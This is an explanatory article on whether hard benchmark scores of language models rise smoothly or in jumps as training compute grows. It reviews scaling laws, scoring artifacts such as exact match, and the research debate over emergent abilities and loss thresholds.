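# Do hard benchmark scores rise smoothly or in jumps as small language models get more training compute?

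## Model size, training compute and what a benchmark score can show

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers improve such models largely by giving them more adjustable numbers, training them on more text and using more computation to do so. As models are scaled up this way, their average prediction error falls along a smooth and fairly predictable curve, but their scores on hard mathematics or science tests often don't improve as smoothly. For example, the two smallest models in a series may solve almost nothing on a competition exam while the next larger one solves half of it.

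Since 2022 researchers have disagreed about what a sudden rise in a benchmark score means. The ability may begin at a certain scale. It may instead grow gradually, with the growth hidden by a scoring rule that gives no credit for nearly right answers. Or the score itself may rise smoothly, but too few models of intermediate size have been tested to show it.

### Parameters, tokens and training compute

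A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size. An "8B" model has 8 billion parameters. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in the training text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all those points. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of zero would require predicting every token with certainty, which isn't possible with real text.

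Loss falls slowly as models and training compute grow. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss follows a power law. When data is plentiful, loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies loss by 2^−0.076, a reduction of about 5%. When model size is chosen well for each compute budget, the exponent for compute is about −0.05, so ten times the compute reduces loss by roughly 11%.

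Researchers plot scale on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same width, because each doubling brings roughly the same proportional gain whether it starts from 1 billion parameters or 100 billion. On an ordinary axis running to 32 billion, models of 1, 2 and 4 billion would all fall within the first eighth of the chart.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that the training takes, and a simple rule estimates it. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Training then runs a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change, and that costs about twice as much again, 4N. The total is 6N per token. Over D tokens of training text:

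C ≈ 6ND

One example is Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). Its training compute was 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. They chose the model size and token count to match the compute budget of Gopher, an older and larger model, which they put at 5.76 × 10²³ operations.

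The 6ND rule is approximate. It gives only 5.0 × 10²³ FLOPs for Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) includes a fuller count for three Llama 2 models, which is 12% above the rule for the 7B model and 20% above it for the 70B. Researchers also disagree about which parameters to count. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried six conventions on models as small as 4 million parameters and got a reasonable scaling law from each. Errors of 10 or 20% matter little when neighbouring models differ in compute by a factor of two or more.

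### Scaling ladders and released families

To isolate the effect of scale, researchers build a scaling ladder, a series of models that share one recipe but differ in compute budget. They know each model's budget because they set it. The largest run in the Delphi ladder trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens with a budget of 10²³ operations, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*.

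Small models are more sensitive than large ones to training settings such as the learning rate. When Lourie and colleagues chose settings at random, 7.9% of the choices came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a researcher tunes every size with the same modest effort, the smallest models will tend to fall further short of their best performance, and the improvement with size will look steeper than it should.

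Most models that people use belong to released families, such as Google's Gemma 4. Developers publish the parameter counts but often leave out the training compute, so outsiders plot scores against model size instead. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) plots scores against both, and the curves have similar shapes because most families at the time scaled compute roughly in proportion to parameters. This happens when every model in a family trains on the same amount of text. If the developer instead increases the text in proportion to model size, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, doubling the parameters quadruples the compute. A rise in score that takes one doubling of size then takes two doublings of compute, so it looks half as steep on a compute axis.

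Wei and colleagues also warned that no single number captures scale. They pointed to Chinchilla, which has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used similar training compute and beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Ranking the two models by parameter count would therefore put them in the wrong order.

Model size is an even worse guide to training compute for newer designs. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for any given token, so its active parameter count is much smaller than its total. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion parameters in total and 3.6 billion active, while gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion and 5.1 billion. The larger model therefore has 5.6 times as many total parameters but only 1.4 times as many active ones. Its training took 9 times the compute, according to figures in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla,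 2026). Size is also an unreliable guide across years. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models have been shrinking, relative to the size that Chinchilla's rule would recommend for their compute, by a factor of about 0.58 a year. A recent 4B model was therefore probably trained on far more text than a 4B model from 2022.

Post-training, the work developers do on a model after the initial next-token stage, also adds compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) shows how to count this compute for Qwen3 models, which are dense, meaning that they use every parameter for every token. Fine-tuning on worked examples follows the same formula as pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at problems, a reference model evaluates them, and the model is updated. By the rules above, these three steps take about 2N, 2N and 6N operations, respectively,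 for each token generated. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, so it benefits from compute that its own total doesn't include.

### Compute spent on the answer

Developers pay for training once. Running the model costs compute again with every answer, and since late 2024 many models have used a great deal of it, writing out long chains of reasoning before they commit to a result. This answer-time compute can partly replace training compute. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison on a test of graduate-level science, models with about 10²⁴ operations of training needed 1.6 million tokens of output to reach a score of 70%. Models with about ten times the training compute got there with 111,000. (The article puts the exchange rate at 1.4 orders of magnitude of answer-time compute, or 25-fold, for each tenfold saving in training. The token counts in this example give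 about 14-fold.)

The substitution has limits, since scores level off after a certain number of tokens. But it means that a chart of score against size is fair only if all the models had comparable token limits. A small model that reaches its limit halfway through a proof gets a zero because of the test's settings as well as its training.

### Six tests, their floors and their ceilings

Arguments about jumps keep returning to the same few tests.

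| Test | Subject | Questions | Answer format | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 1,319 in the test set | A number | Near 0% |
| AIME 2025 | American competition mathematics for school students | 30 | An integer from 000 to 999 | About 0.1% |
| HMMT | Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament | Usually 30 per contest | A number or formula | Near 0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | 198 | One of four options | 25% |
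| BigBench Extra Hard | 23 kinds of reasoning task | About 4,500 | Options or short answers, depending on the task | Low, varies by task |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in dozens of subjects | 2,500, of which 2,158 are text-only | Options or short answers | A few per cent |

A benchmark's floor is the score of a model that lacks the tested ability altogether. Blind guessing earns 25% on GPQA Diamond, so a score of 27% there is almost no evidence of ability, while 27% on AIME means the model solved eight hard problems. PhD-level experts score 65% on GPQA Diamond and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, a page from an independent testing company. Scores move in larger steps when a benchmark has fewer questions. One problem is worth 3.3 percentage points on AIME and half a point on GPQA Diamond.

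These tests usually use exact-match scoring, which gives credit only for a correct final answer. A model that sets up an AIME problem correctly but makes a mistake in the last line gets the same zero as one that writes gibberish.

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates the models. The strongest models of late 2026 have reached this point on much of school-level mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems are far harder than any on AIME. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' account of its methods, now lists AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and the full Humanity's Last Exam as legacy evaluations.

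Humanity's Last Exam has remained difficult for the longest of the three benchmarks. The top score on its leaderboard in August 2026 was 55.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That score predates the upgrade announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the best score today is probably higher.

The older tests are still useful for small models, because saturation depends on which models are being tested. AIME clearly separates a 4B model that solves eight problems from a 16B model that solves 22, even though it can't rank two frontier models that both solve 29 or 30.

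### Smooth, steep, jump and threshold

Much of the confusion in this field comes from four words. A curve is *smooth* if a small increase in scale always brings a small change in score, with no breaks or kinks. It is *steep* if the score changes a lot with each doubling of scale, and a curve can be both smooth and steep. A *jump* is a large rise in score between two neighbouring sizes among the models tested, whatever the cause. A *threshold* is a scale, or a level of loss, at which an ability itself begins to appear. A threshold would produce a jump, but so would several other things.

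An invented test makes the difference concrete. Suppose that scores on it follow a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that starts near zero, climbs through the middle and flattens near 100%. Sigmoids are easiest to handle in log-odds. If p is the share of questions answered correctly, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. On this scale an S-curve becomes a straight line, and its slope measures how steep it is. Let the slope be 1 unit per doubling of parameters and put the midpoint at 8B:

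| Parameters | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 16B | 32B | 64B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Each doubling of model size in this table multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.7, so no size is special. But the doubling from 1B to 2B adds 7 points to the score, while the one from 4B to 8B adds 23.

Researchers who test models of different sizes can read their scores correctly and still reach different conclusions about the same smooth curve. Someone with only 1B and 2B models sees scores of 5% and 12%. On a 30-problem test, that is the difference between solving one or two problems and solving three or four, so they report little progress. Someone with 1B and 8B models sees the score rise from 5% to 50% in a single step and reports a jump. A third person, with 32B and 64B models, sees it rise from 88%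 to 95% and concludes that the test is saturated and scale has stopped helping.

A multiple-choice format compresses low scores further. If the models guess among four options whenever they don't know the answer, the score becomes 25% plus three quarters of the figure in the table. The 1B model would then score about 29%, which is hard to distinguish from pure guessing on a 198-question test, even though the model knows some of the answers.

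A jump in score between models of adjacent sizes also doesn't prove that the underlying curve is discontinuous. If the slope rises to 3 log-odds units per doubling, the scores at 4B, 8B and 16B become 5%, 50% and 95%. The curve is steeper but just as smooth, and a family whose sizes double at each step would have only one or two models scoring between 5% and 95%.

A real threshold requires a different formula from the plain sigmoid, which approaches zero as models shrink but never reaches it. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) fits scores with a curve that can stay flat at the floor up to an emergence point, then follow a sigmoid and level off below 100%. In the invented example, with its original slope, a model with 250 million parameters would still have a 0.7% chance of answering each question correctly. On a 30-problem test, it would score zero about four times in five, the same score a model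 below a threshold would get.

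## The 2022 claim of emergent abilities and the reply that scoring creates the jumps

The dispute began when Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks that small language models failed and much larger ones could do. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a chart, the score stays close to the level of random guessing until the models reach a critical scale, then climbs well above that level. Their definition also includes the claim that extrapolating from the smaller models would have missed the rise, and this claim caused much of the later disagreement.

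Their paper is mainly a survey of earlier results. Most of the curves come from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The models range from 2.1 million to 540 billion parameters.

On arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10²² training operations. LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations, five times as much compute. Wei and colleagues stress that the scale at which an ability emerges isn't a fixed property of that ability. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) gives GPT-3's results for three-digit addition alone. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the 13B model 8% of the time and the 175B model 80%.

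Another curve shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing would score 25%. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while the largest models, with 70 to 280 billion, did much better. But each family was tested at very few sizes. Gopher went from 7.1 billion parameters straight to 280 billion, a gap of 5.3 doublings. The invented sigmoid in the previous section would climb from 7% to 93% over a gap that wide if its midpoint fell in the middle, even though it has no threshold.

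The claim about prediction has better support from Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored at chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested trying a different design. PaLM later scored above chance without that redesign, using 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations.

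### Which tasks improved abruptly

Many of the examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of the BIG-bench authors, reports that scores rose gradually and predictably with scale on tasks that depend on knowledge or memorisation. Scores rose abruptly on tasks with several steps or components, and on tasks with brittle scoring rules. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that the BIG-bench team noticed the jumps disappeared under scores that allow partial credit.

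Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They listed 58 as improving smoothly, 67 as emergent and 45 as tasks on which no model beat chance. The other 40 were too noisy or didn't fit these groups. They found no clear trend in which types of task were emergent, though a smaller share of arithmetic and mathematics tasks were emergent than they expected. Sorting like this takes judgement, and Berti and colleagues count periodic elements, a chemistry task, among BIG-bench's abrupt tasks, while Wei and colleagues list it as smooth.

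Wei and colleagues also considered the possibility that scoring produced the jumps. On six emergent tasks, they compared LaMDA's scores with its loss on the correct answers. Loss improved even among models of up to 27 billion parameters, whose scores were near chance, so the small models were making progress that the scores didn't show. But on three tasks in which models write their own answers, scores still rose sharply under every partial-credit measure that BIG-bench offered. They concluded that scoring was at best an incomplete explanation.

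### How exact-match scoring magnifies small gains

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring explains much more than that. Their reasoning starts with a problem that takes k steps, where a model gets each step right with probability q. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting the first two right is q × q, the chance of getting the first three right is q³, and so on:

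P(all k steps right) = q^k

Exact-match scoring gives credit only when every step is right, so over many such problems the score is about q^k. A partial-credit score could count the wrong steps instead. There are k(1 − q) of them on average, and that number falls in a straight line as q rises. For a problem with 20 steps:

| Chance of getting each step right (q) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
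|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match score | 0.08% | 1.2% | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| Average number of wrong steps | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

Raising q from 0.70 to 0.80 cuts the model's mistakes by a third but barely changes its score, while raising q from 0.90 to 0.99 increases the score by 70 points.

Schaeffer and colleagues link q to scale through the loss. If each step is one token, q is the probability of the correct token, e^(−loss), and the exact-match score over k tokens is e^(−k × loss). If the loss falls as a power law in scale, the score follows an S-shaped curve against scale on a logarithmic axis, without any threshold.

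GPT-3's results on three-digit addition allow a rough check. If all the problems are equally hard, the total loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of the score. This loss is 2.5 for the 13B model and 0.22 for the 175B model, so it falls 11-fold while the model grows 13-fold. Extending the power law through these two points down to 6 billion parameters gives a score of about 0.6%, which agrees with the reported results.

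But the same calculation shows that the smooth fall in average loss isn't enough to explain the rise. For each doubling of model size, loss nearly halves on these sums, whereas Kaplan and colleagues found that it falls by about 5% on ordinary text. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because some of the loss on ordinary text can't be removed. Scoring makes the curve look more dramatic, but the models must also be improving much faster at addition than at predicting text in general.

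### When the steps aren't independent

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real steps aren't independent. One reason is that questions vary in difficulty. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right on half of the questions and 81% on the other half. Its average per-step accuracy is 90%, but it solves 42% of the questions rather than the 12% in the table. In the extreme case, a model gets every step right on 90% of the questions and every step wrong on the rest, so its exact-match score is also 90% and the scoring rule causes no distortion. Varied difficulty therefore tends to make the real curve less steep than q^k.

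Mistakes also lead to more mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model's later accuracy fell after researchers inserted wrong earlier outputs into its history. Under exact match, this effect doesn't push the score below what the formula predicts, because the first mistake already makes the whole answer wrong. By the chain rule of probability, which *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) applies to reasoning chains, overall success depends on the chance of getting each step right when all the earlier ones were right. A researcher who estimates q from every step, including those that follow a mistake, will get too low a value and underestimate the score.

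It's also hard to know what k is. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that success on long outputs depends on a few decisive tokens. If so, k is much smaller than the number of tokens in the answer. A model that fixes its own mistakes will also do better than q^k.

Jumps on multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because these questions have no chain of steps. The usual rule marks a question right if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. With two options, raising that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from zero to full marks, and if many questions pass 0.5 at about the same scale, the total score jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues instead use the Brier score, which for a two-option question is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct answer. In this example it moves only from 0.26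 to 0.24 (lower is better).

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on GPT-3 models, which they could query directly in four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt.

Exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. The improvement looked smooth when the same outputs were rescored by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. Answer length also had roughly the effect the theory predicts. Exact-match accuracy shrank by a similar factor with each extra digit, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

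This is good evidence that the scoring rule shapes the curve, but weaker evidence that skill at arithmetic grows smoothly. The largest model is 26 times the size of the next one, and there are no edit distance scores for sizes in between. Berti and colleagues also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic at all. They point out that 4237 + 5487 is 9724, so an answer of 2724 is wrong by 7,000 but only one edit away. A model could also improve its edit distance by learning how many digits an answer should have, without learning to add.

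### Scores just above zero

Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that a model with a weak ability can score zero on a small test. The model in the table with q = 0.70 would need about 1,250 questions to get one right on average. One emergent BIG-bench task that Wei and colleagues examined, on logical arguments, had only 32 questions.

When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance, including the smallest. This rules out a strict threshold for these tasks within the range of sizes tested, because models below a threshold should score no better than chance. Berti and colleagues object that the chart uses a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes the curves look smoother. On longer answers, accuracy still rises from under 10% to nearly 100% between about 10 billion and 100 billion parameters. Accuracy can therefore be above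 chance at every size tested and still jump as models grow.

### Surveying BIG-bench's metrics

Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't query most of the other model families, so they used published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that if abilities really emerge, the jumps should appear under any reasonable metric. They found possible emergence under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a set of examples that Wei had labelled by hand, exact match and the multiple-choice rule accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

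The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench results use those two metrics. If most do, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. Many of the other metrics, such as the one for gender bias, suit only a few tasks. The cut-off for emergence matters too. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues required a score above 100 on BIG-bench's measure of abruptness. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a task would produce only 8.5 on that measure.

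A more direct test changed only the metric. BIG-bench had published LaMDA's outputs, so Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under the multiple-choice metric and rescored them with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared. According to Berti and colleagues, the test covered only three tasks, and one of them hadn't jumped even under the original metric.

In the 2022 results, three tasks still showed jumps under partial-credit scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that some partial-credit metrics are themselves abrupt. BLEU, a common score for translations, compares sequences of up to four words with a reference text. If no four-word sequence matches, the whole score is zero, even if all the shorter ones match. In their simulations, both BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, another text-overlap score, fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly. A sharp rise under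 either metric is therefore weak evidence of a threshold.

They also warn about chance. BIG-bench offers so many combinations of task, metric and model family that a few abrupt curves might turn up at random. (They put the number at about a million, but their own figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to 88,000.)

### Making vision models jump

In the last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps on purpose. They chose image models because, as far as they knew, no one had reported jumps in them.

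"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes three experiments with networks trained on images. In the first, small networks of different sizes learned to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when a new score counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off, the ability appeared suddenly for some cut-offs. In the second, transformers of different sizes learned to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but when the score required several characters in a row to be right, the curve looked like a published emergent ability. The third experiment used handwritten digits and a different kind of network, and gave the same result.

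These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump even without language tasks or very large models. They can't show that this happened with GPT-3 or PaLM. Schaeffer and colleagues write that they are not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Wei's answer on prediction

Jason Wei responded in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric but thinks exact match is often the right measure. In his example, someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but he thinks giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and wouldn't help test whether the model can add.

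His stronger argument concerns forecasting. A smooth substitute score would be very valuable if researchers could use it to predict larger models' exact-match results, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. His own team had found in 2022 that loss improved smoothly, but this hadn't let them predict when scores would rise.

The q^k formula shows why this is difficult. Suppose a researcher forecasts that the next model will get 95% of steps right on a 20-step problem, and the true figure is 97%. That two-point error in q means the predicted score is 36% when the actual score is 54%, so smoothness helps with prediction only if the measurements are precise enough. The researcher also has to know k and how strongly the steps depend on one another.

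Some substitute scores weren't smooth. Wei cites the task of transliterating the International Phonetic Alphabet, where LaMDA's loss has a large kink at the scale where its score rises. Another result in the 2022 paper makes smooth loss harder to interpret. On three multiple-choice tasks, larger LaMDA models gave higher average log-probabilities to both correct and incorrect answers, because they made fewer extreme predictions. The two averages separated only at a certain scale, and accuracy rose substantially as they did. Before that point, loss fell partly because the models' guesses were better calibrated, not because the models were getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

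Wei also considers the objection that a model family with enough intermediate sizes would show a continuous curve. He allows that it might, but says the flat part would still give no warning of the rise. This claim about forecasting doesn't require a threshold in the model, because a smooth S-curve measured with a small test would also look flat before it rose.

Forecasting remained difficult for some time. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) contrasts the well-established scaling laws for loss with much less conclusive results for specific abilities. But forecasting has improved since Wei's post. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites PassUntil, a method that uses small models to predict a larger model's chance of solving individual problems.

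### A proof that small steps can produce a jump

In June 2026, Alpay and Alakkad turned the scoring argument into a theorem in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*. They consider a quantity that rises towards 1 with scale, such as a model's confidence in a correct answer, and a score that is 0 while the quantity is below a cut-off and 1 once it reaches the cut-off. They prove that for any limit on how much the quantity can rise in one step, however small, some curve stays within the limit and still makes the score jump from 0 to 1.

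In their worked example, confidence at scale n is 1 − 1/n and the cut-off is 0.9. From scale 9 to scale 10, confidence rises only from 0.889 to 0.900, but the score goes from 0 to 1.

They also derive the q^k rule for answers with several fields that must all be correct, and work out how much the extra fields delay success. If the error in each field shrinks in proportion to n^(−α), an answer with k fields reaches the cut-off at a scale up to about k^(1/α) times larger than a one-field answer. In the example, α is 1, so requiring two fields instead of one raises the required scale from 10 to 20. The delay is longer when improvement is slower. If α were 0.5, two fields could require four times the scale.

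Alpay and Alakkad then tested the idea on nine language models from five developers. Six of their 23 questions asked for two numbers, and both had to be right. Eight models got none of these questions right, while Qwen3 14B got all six. Five other questions needed only one judgement, and every model got between three and five of them right. Alpay and Alakkad interpret the contrast as a jump created by scoring.

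The data don't support that interpretation very well. With partial credit, the eight weaker models earned at most 1 point out of 6 on the two-number questions and Qwen3 14B earned all 6, so the jump doesn't depend on requiring both numbers to be right. The single-judgement questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get about half of them right, which leaves little room for a jump. The models also aren't a series that differs only in scale. Qwen3 14B is smaller than Gemma 3 27B, which scored zero on the two-number questions. Alpay and Alakkad call the test deliberately small and say it isn't evidence for their theorems.

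The theorem doesn't depend on that test. It shows that a score can jump without a jump in the underlying ability, but not that abilities always grow smoothly. If q itself rose suddenly at some scale, q^k would too, and the exact-match curve could look the same. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss two theories that would allow real jumps. In one, the power law for performance has a break in it. In the other, models learn discrete skills, and a task becomes possible once a model has all the skills the task requires.

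Researchers have to measure the underlying quantity directly to tell these possibilities apart. Alpay and Alakkad say that a discontinuity in a continuous score would be evidence of a real discontinuity in the model, as long as thresholding or rounding didn't cause it. Researchers have since reported sharp transitions of this kind. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Berti and colleagues describe work by Du and colleagues in which jumps remained under continuous scores. They also describe experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which training runs with different random seeds still split into successes and failures under a continuous score.

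## Experiments in which jumps remained under continuous scores

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested their models during training, which gave them many more data points than testing only the finished models. They saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens and ran 12 tests on it. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 3, 3 and 2.5 trillion tokens respectively, which works out to roughly 60 to 70 checkpoints per model.

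All three models learned from the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and almost the same design. Loss depends on the text and on how the tokenizer splits it, so keeping both fixed makes the models' losses comparable. This let Du and colleagues plot test scores against loss instead of model size.

### A threshold at a loss of about 2.2

On that chart, the points from all three models fall on the same curve, so a small model late in training scores about the same as a large model early in training if their losses match. When Du and colleagues plotted the scores against compute instead, the models followed separate curves on most tests. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Again, models with equal loss had similar scores.

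On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved from the start of training. The other four were MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese version of GSM8K, and C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam similar to MMLU. On these four, all three models scored at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. None of the 28 smaller models, which were trained on at most 500 billion tokens, scored clearly above that level.

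Scores stayed flat until loss fell below 2.2, then climbed gradually. Because they didn't leap from one level to another, the result is good evidence of a threshold but much weaker evidence of a jump. Berti and colleagues describe it as an abrupt improvement, which exaggerates it.

### What the continuous scores showed

Du and colleagues tested the scoring explanation by rescoring the MMLU and C-Eval checkpoints with two continuous scores. One of these, the average probability that the model gave to the correct option, began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did. If the models had been improving steadily while accuracy stayed flat, this probability should have risen well before the threshold.

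The other was the Brier score, which for four options adds up the squared errors on all of them. It improved before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that the models weren't getting better at the questions. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 0 on the quarter of questions where A is right and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75 on every question. A model that shifts from the first behavior to the second therefore halves its error without learning anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 is better than guessing, and the models didn't reach one until their loss passed the threshold.

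Du and colleagues make the same objection to the test in which Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA with the Brier score and the jumps disappeared. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options. If so, guessing would score 0.25 on a question with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. The smaller models would then have improved smoothly while still scoring worse than guessing.

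The rescoring covered only MMLU and C-Eval. GSM8K requires an exact final answer after several steps of arithmetic, so the q^k argument from the previous section could still explain its flat stretch.

### How a smooth loss can produce a threshold

A threshold in loss doesn't require any break in the loss itself. With the number of training tokens fixed, loss follows a power law plus a constant:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

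Here N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and N₀ and α are constants. Du and colleagues add a rule for the score. It stays at the guessing level while L is above some value η, and improves as L falls below it. Setting L(N) equal to η and solving for N gives the model size at which the score leaves the floor:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

In an invented example, the irreducible loss L∞ is 1.8 and a 1B model has a loss of 2.4, so 0.6 of its loss is removable. Each doubling of model size cuts the removable part by 15%. The score stays at 25% until the loss falls to 2.2, then rises one percentage point for every further 0.01 drop in loss.

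| Parameters | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 16B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.40 | 2.31 | 2.23 | 2.17 | 2.11 | 2.07 |
| Score | 25% | 25% | 25% | 28% | 34% | 38% |

Nothing unusual happens to the loss between 4B and 8B, but the first three models alone give no reason to expect the improvement.

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the threshold that the formula only describes, based on the model's limited capacity. The researchers mixed ordinary web text with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, then tested how many of the facts the models could recall. With 320,000 biographies, the smallest models recalled almost nothing, but above a critical model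 size, recall rose quickly to more than 60%. The critical size was smaller when biographies made up a larger share of the training text.

More training didn't remove the threshold. Gu and colleagues kept training a 70M model on text that was 20% biographies until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, but the model still recalled almost none of them. The sharp transition also appeared in the model's loss on the biographies, which is a continuous score.

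In their theory, a well-trained model uses each unit of its limited capacity where it reduces total loss the most. Learning common patterns in web text reduces the loss a lot, while learning rarer ones reduces it less and less. Each biographical fact reduces the loss by about the same amount. A small model therefore uses all its capacity for web text. As the model grows, the benefit of learning the next web pattern falls until it equals the benefit of learning another biography, and from then on the extra capacity goes to biographies. Because the two benefits are equal at that point, the switch causes no bump in the total loss.

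This can look very sudden when each model in a series is twice the size of the last. If the switch comes at 100 units of capacity and storing all the biographies takes another 100, a model with 100 units stores none of them and a model with 200 stores them all.

Berti and colleagues present competition for capacity as the mechanism behind loss thresholds. It may be, but Gu and colleagues studied memorised facts and a few simple reasoning tasks, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. They didn't test whether it produces the threshold on MMLU.

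### Limits of loss as a predictor

The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' own text and tokenizer. They also checked two open model families, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia, and found that scores there mostly followed a single curve against loss. But they couldn't test the threshold on either family, because the largest Pythia model doesn't beat guessing on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta hadn't published the LLaMA curves for those tests.

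A toy experiment gives some support for the idea. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), larger models learned to recall earlier material after fewer training examples than smaller ones, but nearly all the sizes did so at about the same loss. In one comparison, the smallest model learned to do this at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

Models with equal loss can still differ in ability. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same perplexity, a measure calculated from loss, but very different abilities after a shift in the data.

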